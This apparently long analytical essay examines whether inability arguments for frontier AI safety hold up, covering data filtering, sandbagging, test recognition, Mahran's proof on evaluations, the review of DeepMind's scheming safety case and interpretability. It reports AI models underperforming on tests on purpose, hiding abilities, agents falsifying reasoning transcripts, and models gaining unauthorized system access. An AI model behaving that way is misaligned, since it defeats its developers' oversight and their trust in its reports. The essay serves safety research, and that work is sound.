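This weakens the case for filtering, since the models found rules they could not have learned from any document in their training data. But the scoring did not penalize models for adding false rules, and one false step can ruin a real procedure. Simulated experiments also need no materials, whereas work with a real pathogen does, and Bengio and colleagues list screening of DNA orders among the defenses that could stop someone from obtaining them.

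In early runs, some models looked through leftover logs from previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, because a capable agent will use any relevant evidence it can reach. A filtered model with internet access would probably also look up what it didn't know.

There is less evidence about continual learning. In a separate task, designing a material from 40 ingredients, Rowstron and Chadha let models pass general strategies from one run to the next. This and other additions brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. These models only kept notes, but future models may update their own weights. A developer's inability argument could then go out of date without anyone tampering with the model, because the model had learned something relevant after the tests.

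### What could a developer remove to prevent hacking?

A developer could start by deleting descriptions of past attacks, instructions for hacking tools and lists of known software flaws from the training data. The model would then have to rediscover tricks that hackers already share.

A strong model might be able to work out an attack it was never taught without much difficulty. One of the oldest kinds of flaw occurs when a program reserves space for, say, 64 characters and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A longer input overwrites the neighboring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. Even if a filter removed every explanation of this attack from the training data, the model would still need knowledge of how memory works to fix ordinary bugs. It could also enter a very long input and see what happened.

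Filtering might work better for hiding facts about particular targets. Someone who wants to sabotage a water company needs to know how its control equipment works, which can't be learned from general programming. But the engineers who maintain the equipment need the same information, and an attacker who has the manual can give it to the model.

Research on GRAM, the method that confines subjects to removable modules, has not yet answered the question. Roland and colleagues did not test whether their models could still find or exploit software flaws, and models that small probably couldn't have done so anyway. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to start with a model that is good at hacking, remove the cybersecurity material, and show that the model could still write good software but no longer break into it.

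### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the US National Security Agency had called such discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

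The companies did not name the algorithms or explain how much of the work the models did. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Even from these few details, it is hard to see how data filtering could have helped. If nobody had published the weaknesses, no training document described them, so there was nothing specific to delete. A developer could have removed all research on code-breaking, but cryptography depends on mathematics that has many other uses.

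For example, though this may be unrelated to the new findings, some encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Multiplying 61 by 53 gives 3,233, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes some searching. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search is impractical by publicly known methods on ordinary computers. A mathematician who discovered a fast way to do it would have broken the encryption, even if they had never read about codes.

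To rule that out, a filter would have to remove number theory and much of algebra, which would make the model far less useful for science and engineering. Removing only the research on code-breaking might have delayed the discoveries, but nobody has tested this, and a model good enough at mathematics might not need that research.

The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and said they were adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not describe the safeguards or announce any attempt to remove the ability to develop such attacks. If a model keeps that ability, the safeguards have to distinguish attacks from ordinary mathematics, and a user could ask for the theorem behind an attack without mentioning encryption.

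### Dangers that nobody has thought of

OpenAI and Anthropic knew that code-breaking could be dangerous, so they tested for it. But a developer cannot design a filter or set a capability threshold for a danger nobody has recognized.

Shah and colleagues give the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in normal living things. In 2024, scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. Without that warning, Shah and colleagues write, an AI system doing research might have developed mirror life unaware of the risks. They class this as a mistake rather than misuse because neither the user nor the system intends any harm. It would become misuse if someone noticed the danger and decided to exploit it.

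A developer filtering training data in 2020 would have had little reason to remove papers on mirror-image molecules, which interest drug researchers partly because the body breaks them down slowly. It also would not have had a capability threshold for mirror life. After the warning, it could have filtered the subject out of its next model, but it could not have recalled open-weight models that had already learned it.

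Removing a broad subject gives some protection against dangers nobody has thought of. A model that knows no virology would struggle to help with any viral weapon, including one no expert has imagined. But a virology filter would probably have kept the papers on mirror-image molecules, which fall outside that subject. Withholding the whole model would protect the public from both known and unknown misuses.

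To limit harm from AI mistakes, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, widening its use in stages, and having a separate system, called a "shield", check whether each action is safe. Engineers used a shield with an AI that cooled data centers, where they could specify safe operating limits, but nobody can specify such limits for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

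Developers can also use their models to look for new dangers, as they did in the cryptography tests. But a successful search produces hazardous knowledge that someone must then protect. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

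### Making re-derivation expensive and visible

In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues responded to the objection that strong models could rebuild whatever knowledge a developer removes. They argued that removal is still worthwhile because a user then has to supply the missing knowledge or have the model derive it. This takes more computing power than using a model that already has the knowledge, since the model might first have to read millions of tokens of virology. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also monitor what users put into the context and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions.

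The extra computation is a small obstacle by itself. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, having a model read five million tokens would cost $25. An attacker would probably put far more effort into choosing the right papers and finding errors in what the model derived from them.

Monitoring could be a bigger obstacle. People wrote most of the papers an attacker would upload, so a classifier or a human reviewer can recognize the subject even if nobody could follow the model's eventual answer. But monitoring means judging each request, which removing knowledge from the model was supposed to make unnecessary. A vaccine researcher might upload the same papers as an attacker, and an attacker might spread them across several accounts. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave out the monitor.

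Monitoring uploaded documents also does nothing about knowledge that the model derives from what it has already learned. A developer may be able to catch this in the model's written reasoning, but only if the model writes the important steps down. *Think Fast* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on tasks that they had to complete without written reasoning. The length of task that leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every 373 days. If that continued for three years, it would grow by a factor of

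*2^(1,095/373) ≈ 7.7*

When a model does not write out its reasoning, a monitor that reads text can check only the request and the answer. If the request sounds harmless and the answer is beyond human understanding, the monitor may be unable to detect that the model has reconstructed the knowledge the developer removed.

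## Whether testers can show that a more capable model lacks an ability

When a model breaks into a practice computer, its testers learn that it can. They learn much less when it fails, because they may have prompted it badly or set the wrong task, or the model may have held back. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not the upper bound that an inability argument needs.

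One example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which overlong input overwrites memory. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

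Barnett and Thiergart go further and deny that failed tests provide strong evidence that an ability is absent. Their claim is too broad for weak models. If a model can't write a working ten-line program however much help it gets, its failure to hack a bank is good evidence that it can't. But their objection gets stronger as models improve.

### Why failures mean less as models improve

Testers can check their elicitation by training the model on worked solutions, but someone has to be able to write those solutions. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known kinds of software flaw. But if a model could find a kind of flaw that no human had noticed, testers would have no examples to train it on.

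Testers also face more skilled attackers as models improve. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse, because testers only have to consider what people can get the model to do. But the testers must be better at this than any attacker. A state with skilled hackers has little reason to spend months getting attacks out of a model that hacks worse than they do. Once the model is better than the hackers, or can do their work on a much larger scale, the effort is worthwhile. The most capable attackers therefore become interested just as the testers' methods start to fail. Testers can keep an advantage by using versions of the model without refusal training and by training the model for the dangerous task, but they lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

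A model may also have an ability that nobody thought to test, because it learns from different material and in a different way than people do. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomes might spot biological threats that people miss. Early warning tests can also fail, because they rely on an easier ability appearing before the dangerous one, and a model might gain both at once.

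Testers may sometimes record a failure when the model has succeeded. This is unlikely with a cyberattack, which either works or doesn't. But when a model describes how to make a chemical, an expert compares the description with what chemists already know. If the model proposes a route that no chemist has tried, the expert may mark it wrong even if it would work, and collecting more such answers wouldn't correct the error.

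A more capable model is also better at deliberately underperforming on tests. To do this well, it has to detect that it is being tested, work out what score would reassure its developers, and get a believable set of questions wrong.

### A proof that tests set a floor but no ceiling

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that testers' failure to notice some differences limits what they can establish about a model.

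The proof starts by grouping together inputs that a model can't tell apart. The full set of groups is the model's partition, and testers have partitions defined the same way. One partition is finer than another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates, plus at least one more. Mahran assumes that a model's reply depends only on what it perceives, so the model must give the same reply to two inputs it can't tell apart.

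A tester has four worked solutions to a problem. Two give the answer 3 and two give the answer 8, and in each pair one solution has valid reasoning and the other has a flaw. The tester looks only at final answers, and so sees two groups of solutions. The tester shows a model each solution in turn and asks for one that looks the same. Mahran calls this an echo test and proves that no other test this tester could grade would establish more about what the model can tell apart.

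The table shows how three models might reply.

| Solution shown | Model that sees everything but hides it | Model that sees only final answers | Model that sees only final answers and reads 8 as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 (fails) |
| Flawed, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 (fails) |

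The model that sees everything gives exactly the same replies as the one that sees only final answers, so the tester can't find out that it reads the reasoning. But the tester can detect the weakness of the model that reads 8 as 3, because that model can't tell the four solutions apart and must give them all the same reply. Whether it always answers 3 or always answers 8, it fails on the solutions with the other digit.

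The general argument is short. Let *f(s)* be what the finer model perceives when it receives input *s*, and *g(s)* what the coarser model perceives. The finer model draws every distinction that the coarser one does, so some rule *h* converts its perceptions into the coarser model's:

*g(s) = h(f(s))*

If the coarser model replies *e(g(s))* to an input *s*, the finer model can reply *e(h(f(s)))*, so their replies match on every input. The finer model only has to ignore some of the information it has. The coarser model can't imitate the finer one in the same way, because it would need information it doesn't have.

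A tester that also checks the reasoning solves only part of the problem. The model that sees everything can now pass by returning a flawed solution whenever it receives one, which proves that it reads the reasoning. But if it keeps returning valid solutions, it fails on both flawed ones, just as a model that can't read the reasoning would. Passing therefore shows that the model can tell apart at least everything that the tester does, but failing shows an inability only if the model was cooperating. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behavior alone has to assume the model's cooperation.

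Asking the model what it can do doesn't help. A test can expose a model that falsely claims to see a difference, but no test of its behavior can disprove a false denial if the model always acts as though it can't see the difference.

Several testers together can distinguish more solutions than any one of them can alone. In the example, a tester who reads only final answers and another who reads only the reasoning can together tell all four solutions apart. A developer with no tester as capable as its model could therefore still strengthen its test by combining specialists who notice different things. Repeating the test with the same AI judge would not help in this way.

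The developer could also use a very capable AI system as a tester, but people would have to trust it about differences they can't see, and it might deliberately underperform too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises the related concern that a company under time pressure can have AI write a coherent safety case without anyone at the company understanding the system well enough to decide whether to release it.

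### How much the proof shows about real models

Mahran's proof concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. A system that copies its input passes every echo test but may understand nothing. A language model that can copy any prompt word for word can tell all prompts apart in Mahran's sense, so it will almost never be coarser than its tester. Such a model usually gets a question wrong because it can't work out the answer, a kind of failure the proof barely covers.

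This also means the proof does not single out superhuman models. A fairly weak language model makes all the distinctions it would need to imitate another model, but it may lack the skill to work out the right replies. Mahran shows that a perfect imitation exists but does not show that a given model could compute it.

Similarly, a chess master can play like a beginner, but not the other way around. To do this, the master has to know how beginners play, including which mistakes they make. A model imitating a weaker one must likewise reproduce the weaker model's typical performance, including its mistakes, and this gets easier as the imitating model becomes more capable.

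A capable model that imitates a weaker one poorly may still go undetected. If a chess master pretending to be a beginner makes odd mistakes, an observer might conclude that the player is an odd beginner. Mahran points out that any pattern of replies could come from some honest model, so testers can detect concealment only if they know independently how honest weak models behave.

In one experiment, models trained to imitate a weaker model were able to hide their abilities from testers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform, and another tried to detect this, mainly by reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The second team classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase. Models that had learned to copy a real weaker model's answers were harder to catch than models trained from instructions to do badly. Because the first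 team trained the models to underperform, the result does not show that a model would learn to do so without such training.

Mahran also does not claim that a model would choose to hold back. To hold back only in tests, a model would also have to tell them from real use. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Google's Gemini models correctly recognized some simulated scenarios as tests, and typically acted more safely when they did. Those scenarios measured whether the models would misbehave, not what they were able to do, but a model that recognizes one kind of test may recognize others.

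More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to hold back only when it is being tested. But testers can't ask a model to sabotage a real power grid, and a request for help with a weapon may look like a test to the model however carefully they word it.

Even the floor is less firm in practice than in the proof, which supposes that the tester tries every input and that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. Real testers can try only a tiny sample, and real models choose their words partly at random. A model that can't tell two inputs apart might pass on both by luck, but Mahran shows that the chance is at most one in four. If the tester tries each input five times, the chance of passing every time is at most

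*(1/4)^5 ≈ 0.1%*

Repetition can therefore repair the floor, but no number of repetitions turns it into a ceiling.

### The outside review of DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming depends heavily on tests the model failed. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, six reviewers describe how they examined the argument. Each spent about a day a week on this for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

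Each reviewer first read the argument alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then tried to show that the system was unsafe, a common way to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases. They worked out their own routes to severe harm, looked for reasons each step might fail, and judged how much the test results supported each claim. They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

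One counterargument is that DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge, overlapped heavily. Nine of them checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail because it was bad at using tools or gave up too easily, rather than because it lacked situational awareness. Each test covered a single session, so none could detect awareness that builds up over many sessions. The reviewers also thought that only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support for DeepMind's claim.

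DeepMind acknowledged that the model might be underperforming on purpose, but it gave no argument for ruling this out. The reviewers object that even modest strategic awareness would give a model the means and the incentive to fail tests designed to detect that awareness. The results are then trustworthy only if the model already lacks it. This objection is especially strong because DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its aims conflicted with its developers', and a developer can't make that claim while relying on the model's cooperation.

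The second counter-case challenges DeepMind's assumption that people would supervise the model at least as well as they supervise employees. An AI system can produce more work than anyone can review, and reviewers get tired or come to trust it too much. In DeepMind's tests, models could sway people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind also conceded that a model might write code too sophisticated for people to understand, which could let it do harm without being stealthy.

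The third objection is that testing the product is not enough. Safety reviews in other dangerous industries also cover how a company controls changes to its product, protects its testing equipment and makes decisions. An AI model used inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. Other dangerous industries also often require evidence that the probability of a severe failure is around one in a billion, which is far too low to show through repeated testing alone.

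The reviewers judged the argument by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not determine whether DeepMind had used it to make one. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and listing many of the doubts itself, and they considered the gaps typical of the field. Their criticisms show that DeepMind had not established that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable, but they don't show that the model was dangerous.

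Google continued to use the tests with Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Google found that the model had not reached the relevant levels, but it described this work as exploratory and had no explicit rules for accepting risk based on it.

### Which doubts apply to misuse

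DeepMind's argument treats the model as the adversary, but in misuse the adversary is the user, who wants the model to do its best. This difference removes some of the reviewers' doubts and strengthens others.

The dispute about how much stealth or situational awareness a model needs matters much less for misuse, because the user can supply both. An attacker knows the target, can explain the situation in the prompt, and handles hiding the crime. A developer therefore can't argue that a model is safe from misuse because it lacks these abilities. The developer also can't assume that the model will be supervised as an employee would be, because an attacker won't police their own use of it.

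The doubts about tests for scheming apply almost unchanged to tests for misuse. Five virology quizzes that all measure recall are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. An arbitrary threshold score is no better justified for hacking than for scheming. Attackers may also have better tools than the testers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, so it calls for conservative tests. Yet under the same framework, Google accepts a model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels, on the grounds that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

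An unreliable ability deserves more weight when the adversary is a user rather than the model itself. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google found Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved on its tests for AI research and misalignment but was too inconsistent to reach the thresholds. Inconsistency may be a real obstacle for a scheming model, since one clumsy attempt could alert its developers, but a hacker can discard the failed attempts.

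Holding back is less worrying if a model does it with everybody, because attackers can't use the hidden ability either. The danger is that an attacker will get help that the testers couldn't, and this could happen without any deceit by the model. Refusal training can make a model decline a dangerous task or do it less well than it could. If the testers mistake this for inability, someone with a good jailbreak may still get the model to do the task, which is another reason to test a version without refusal training.

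An attacker with the weights could also train the model until it stopped holding back. Or a model might hold back only when it recognized a test, so ordinary users would get abilities that its testers never saw. In the worst case, which would combine misuse with misalignment, a model would hide an ability from its developers and use it to help an attacker whose plans suited its own aims. The reviewers note that DeepMind's risk categories don't cover such combinations.

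### Assuming that the model tried

An inability argument based on failed tests depends on the assumption that the model tried to pass them. That is a claim about how the model behaves when its developers want something from it, and so about its alignment. Yet part of the appeal of inability arguments is that they seem to avoid questions about a model's motives, and the reviewers credit DeepMind's version with avoiding the harder problem of proving alignment directly.

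The assumption that a model does its best on a test is much narrower than the assumption that it is fully aligned. A model with bad aims could still do its best on a virology test, perhaps because it doesn't know what the test is for. Developers can make the assumption fairly safely for weak models, which would probably be bad at hiding an ability. It is harder to defend for a model that can recognize tests and imitate weaker models.

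A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. Suppose testers start out thinking that a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. Their tests would reveal the ability in 95% of models that have it and try. If they know that the model tried, then its failure on the tests reduces the probability that it has the ability to

*0.05 / (0.05 + 1) ≈ 4.8%*

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would hold back and imitate a weaker one perfectly. Such a model would fail the tests with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, so after the failures the probability that it has the ability is

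*0.24 / (0.24 + 1) ≈ 19%*

Better tests would hardly help. Even if they revealed the ability in every model that tried, the probability that the model has it would fall only to 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. To lower that probability to 1% with behavioral tests, the testers would have to be about 99% sure that a model with the ability would not hide it.

Developers have started to address models' motives explicitly. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), on the risk of sabotage by its models, claims that the models are weak at deception on complex tasks. Anthropic says it is not highly confident in how well it elicited these abilities, and it considers whether deception could have distorted the results. It separately claims that the models have no consistent dangerous goals.

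The 2026 version of Google's framework adds a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level can still be acceptable if Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The framework therefore relies explicitly on alignment, but only for models that reach the level. If a model stayed below the level by deliberately failing the tests, Google would accept it because it appeared to lack the ability, and the framework would not require anyone to examine its propensities.

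## Evidence of inability that does not depend on the testers' skill

When a model is more capable than its testers, it may fail their tests because they set the wrong tasks, prompted it badly or were deceived. A developer can look for evidence that depends less on the testers' skill. Computers can score some tasks automatically, and further training can make the results depend less on the model's willingness to try. The developer can also use its records of how it built the model and examine the model's internal activity. None of this evidence is enough by itself to show that a general superhuman system lacks a capability, but some of it does not weaken as models improve.

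### Tasks that score themselves

A program can confirm that a model has taken control of a practice server, even if nobody understands the attack. Similarly, a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof that no mathematician could follow. Automatic checks like these remove the risk that an expert marks a correct but unfamiliar answer wrong, and they let testers set tasks they can't do themselves. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 roughly 830 pieces of up-to-date software and no hints, Anthropic could count the 17 complete takeovers without checking the model's reasoning.

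The other 813 results are harder to interpret, because a failure is evidence of inability only if the task is possible. Suppose testers give a model 100 programs, only 10 of which have a flaw that anyone could exploit, and the model breaks into none. For breakable programs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is

*1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%*

and not the 3% that 100 failures seem to imply. Testers usually don't know how many of the programs are breakable. They can plant flaws to be sure, but then they test only for the kinds of flaw they know how to plant.

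Testers also need a safe place to run the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could see their full ability, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Stricter isolation would prevent this, but it could also remove tools that a real attacker would give the model. For biological weapons, the only test that could be scored entirely without a grader's judgment would involve making the weapon.

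### Training the model on the tested task

Automatic scoring doesn't show whether the model performed as well as it could. To address this, testers can train the model on correct solutions to the task and then test it again. Each training step changes the weights to make such solutions more likely, so the score depends less on any tendency to withhold them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the exercise in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to catch them, training on a single worked solution restored all of the underperforming models' lost performance on that task. Sometimes it raised scores further. One model was underperforming by about 13 percentage points on hacking exercises, and training on a single solution raised its score by about 35 points. A model that had not been trained to underperform also gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

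Such gains mislead a tester trying to identify dishonest models, but they are less of a problem for an inability argument. If training teaches the model something new, the developer overestimates its ability and adds safeguards that may be unnecessary.

But someone still has to write the solutions. In the auditing game, Claude Opus wrote them, and it was more capable than the models under test. The developer of the world's most capable model can't get solutions from a more capable one.

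Reinforcement learning seems to offer a way around this, because it needs only a score for each attempt, which self-scoring tasks provide. But it can only strengthen behavior that the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to underperform on selected tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore its ability. On a coding benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of test cases and the altered one about 20%. Reinforcement learning barely improved the most thoroughly altered version, even though that version kept its full ability in other contexts.

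Training on correct solutions restored the coding ability in about 100 steps. The solutions came from a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, so the teacher doesn't have to be stronger overall than the model it teaches, as long as it can solve the example problems. Jang and colleagues leave to future work whether solutions to easy problems can bring out an ability that no other system has.

The evidence on this is mixed. In the auditing game, training on one task raised a broadly underperforming model's scores on most others, but had almost no effect on a model that held back only on hacking. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports better transfer from adjusting a model's internal activity directly. Across eleven models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance. An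 adjustment derived from grade-school science questions even brought out hazardous knowledge.

That is very promising for testers who can't write hazardous solutions. But the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model hold back. The researchers knew which because they had produced the behavior. A developer worried that its model had learned to hold back on its own would not know which adjustment to make.

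### How often testers detect sandbagging

A developer could also test for sandbagging directly, but testers did poorly at this in the 2025 auditing game. They spent 160 hours on the first phase and classified one of five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models as sandbagging and wrote that they were confident only one model should be deployed, but that model was one of the two sandbagging. After another 80 hours, this time with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Someone flipping a coin for each model would do at least that well about 81% of the time.

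The testers would probably have done better with more time, since they never ran the training that would have exposed the second sandbagging model. Jang and colleagues reported more success in 2026. Another AI system, which read only the models' final answers, reliably distinguished their altered models from honest but weaker ones. They call this encouraging but expected, because the models had learned to underperform through narrow training and reasoned openly about doing so.

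A good detector would help an inability argument considerably. In the previous section's invented example, a model that failed its tests still had a 19% chance of having the dangerous ability, because 20% of capable models would hide it and the tests would miss it in 5% of the rest. Now add a detector that catches half of the models that hide their ability and never flags an honest one. If it flags nothing, the chance falls to

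*(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 1) ≈ 12%*

A detector that caught 90% would reduce it to about 6%. But nobody can measure a detector's catch rate on models that learned to hide dangerous abilities without anyone training them to, because researchers have no collection of such models.

The organizers of the auditing game also did not let the first team's honest models perform much worse than the originals, because no reliable method exists to verify that a model has lost an ability. Developers would need such a method to show that they had removed an ability from a model.

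### What training records can establish

A developer knows which documents its model learned from, how much computation the training used and what behavior it rewarded. Outsiders have rarely been able to check such records, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can see training data, source code and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

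These assessments concern alignment, but similar access would let outsiders check a developer's claim to have filtered virology out of the training data. It could also help them judge whether a model showed its full ability on tests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research roundup, reports that training data describing how evaluations work can make models score as safer on benchmarks. Assessors could search the training data for such descriptions before trusting the scores.

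Whether a record of the training data can show that a model is unable to do something depends on the kind of knowledge required. Suppose a developer generates a random 20-digit code and keeps it out of the training data. The model's chance of guessing the code on one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰, however intelligent it is, because nothing else it has learned gives any information about the code. The record then supports a very strong inability claim, as long as the model can't look the code up.

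A mathematical weakness in an encryption method is at the other extreme, because a strong model might derive it even if the record lists no document that described it. Most hazardous knowledge lies between these extremes.

Developers can't yet calculate where a subject falls on this scale. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly thorough filtering. If so, catching 98% of hazardous documents would be weaker evidence of inability for each new generation of models.

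Limits on scale have a similar problem, because better training methods can get more ability out of the same computation. A developer can argue that a model trained with very little computation is unlikely to be dangerous, but the evidence comes from past models of that size. Limits on tools, such as cutting off internet access, restrict what a model can do by itself but do much less to prevent misuse, because the user can run the model's code or follow its instructions in a laboratory.

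Narrow systems offer the best case for inferring inability from how a system is built. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain, such as chess. A chess engine plays far better than any person, but nobody needs to outplay it to know that it can't help a poisoner, because it learned only about chess and outputs only moves and assessments of positions. This argument stays just as strong however much the engine improves at chess.

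An inability argument can be sound for a narrow system, even a superhuman one, but only for harms outside its domain. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied are narrow, but someone might use one to help design a virus. A narrow system that finds software flaws is dangerous because of that ability. The argument also depends on the system's output being restricted, and a model that writes text or code can in principle express instructions for almost anything. Hospitals could use narrow systems to read X-rays, but companies mostly sell general models because customers want one system for many tasks.

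### Looking for an ability inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. It is attractive for inability arguments because it doesn't require the model to cooperate. Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that a model can defeat testing by behaving differently when watched, but that this does not obviously defeat a tool that reads its computations.

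Henry's example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out more skillful forgeries that it had missed. As far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity.

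Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that might have helped. One AI module translates a model's internal activity into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. But the reward doesn't directly measure whether the description is true, so a plausible description could still mislead a reader.

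Many inability arguments assume that the model didn't treat the test differently from real use, and the tool can check that assumption. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that when Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, signs that the model recognized a test exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the evaluations, the model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. Recognizing a test doesn't mean failing it on purpose, but a developer who read only the written reasoning would have missed these warning signs.

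Anthropic also asked an AI auditor to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Machine Herald (2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that the auditor succeeded in under 3% of trials without the tool and in 12% to 15% with it. Even with this large improvement, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time. Simpler detectors, which learn to recognize patterns of activity associated with deception, also have serious limits. In the auditing game, they correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and gave false alarms when honest models used too many double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that such detectors behave differently from model to model and generalize poorly to new types of deception.

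Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than finding signs of one. Finding a circuit that plans cyberattacks shows that the model has some of the ability, but researchers who find no such circuit may have looked in the wrong place. Internal activity also shows only what the model is computing on a particular prompt, so an ability can remain in the weights without appearing in that activity. To conclude that an ability is absent, researchers would need a nearly complete account of the model and a way to predict what its parts could do together.

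The leading companies have moved away from seeking such an account. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses mostly on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes methods that rely only on the text less useful.

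Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An inability argument would need even more from the tools than monitoring does, because it has to establish that no prompt would ever produce a dangerous plan, rather than detect one when it occurs.

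Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses an encouraging estimate by Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, that about 90% of neurons in one 32-billion-parameter model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Mowshowitz considers the work important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. In a model with a million neurons, the remaining 10% would be 100,000 neurons without a single clear job. Even with a complete list of jobs, a developer would still have to work out what the neurons could accomplish together.

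### Using AI systems as the testers

If people can't test a superhuman model well enough, a developer can use other AI systems to test it. These systems can try far more attacks than people can, and sometimes better ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system the company built to find jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined results of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program, and it met this goal in October, nearly three months early.

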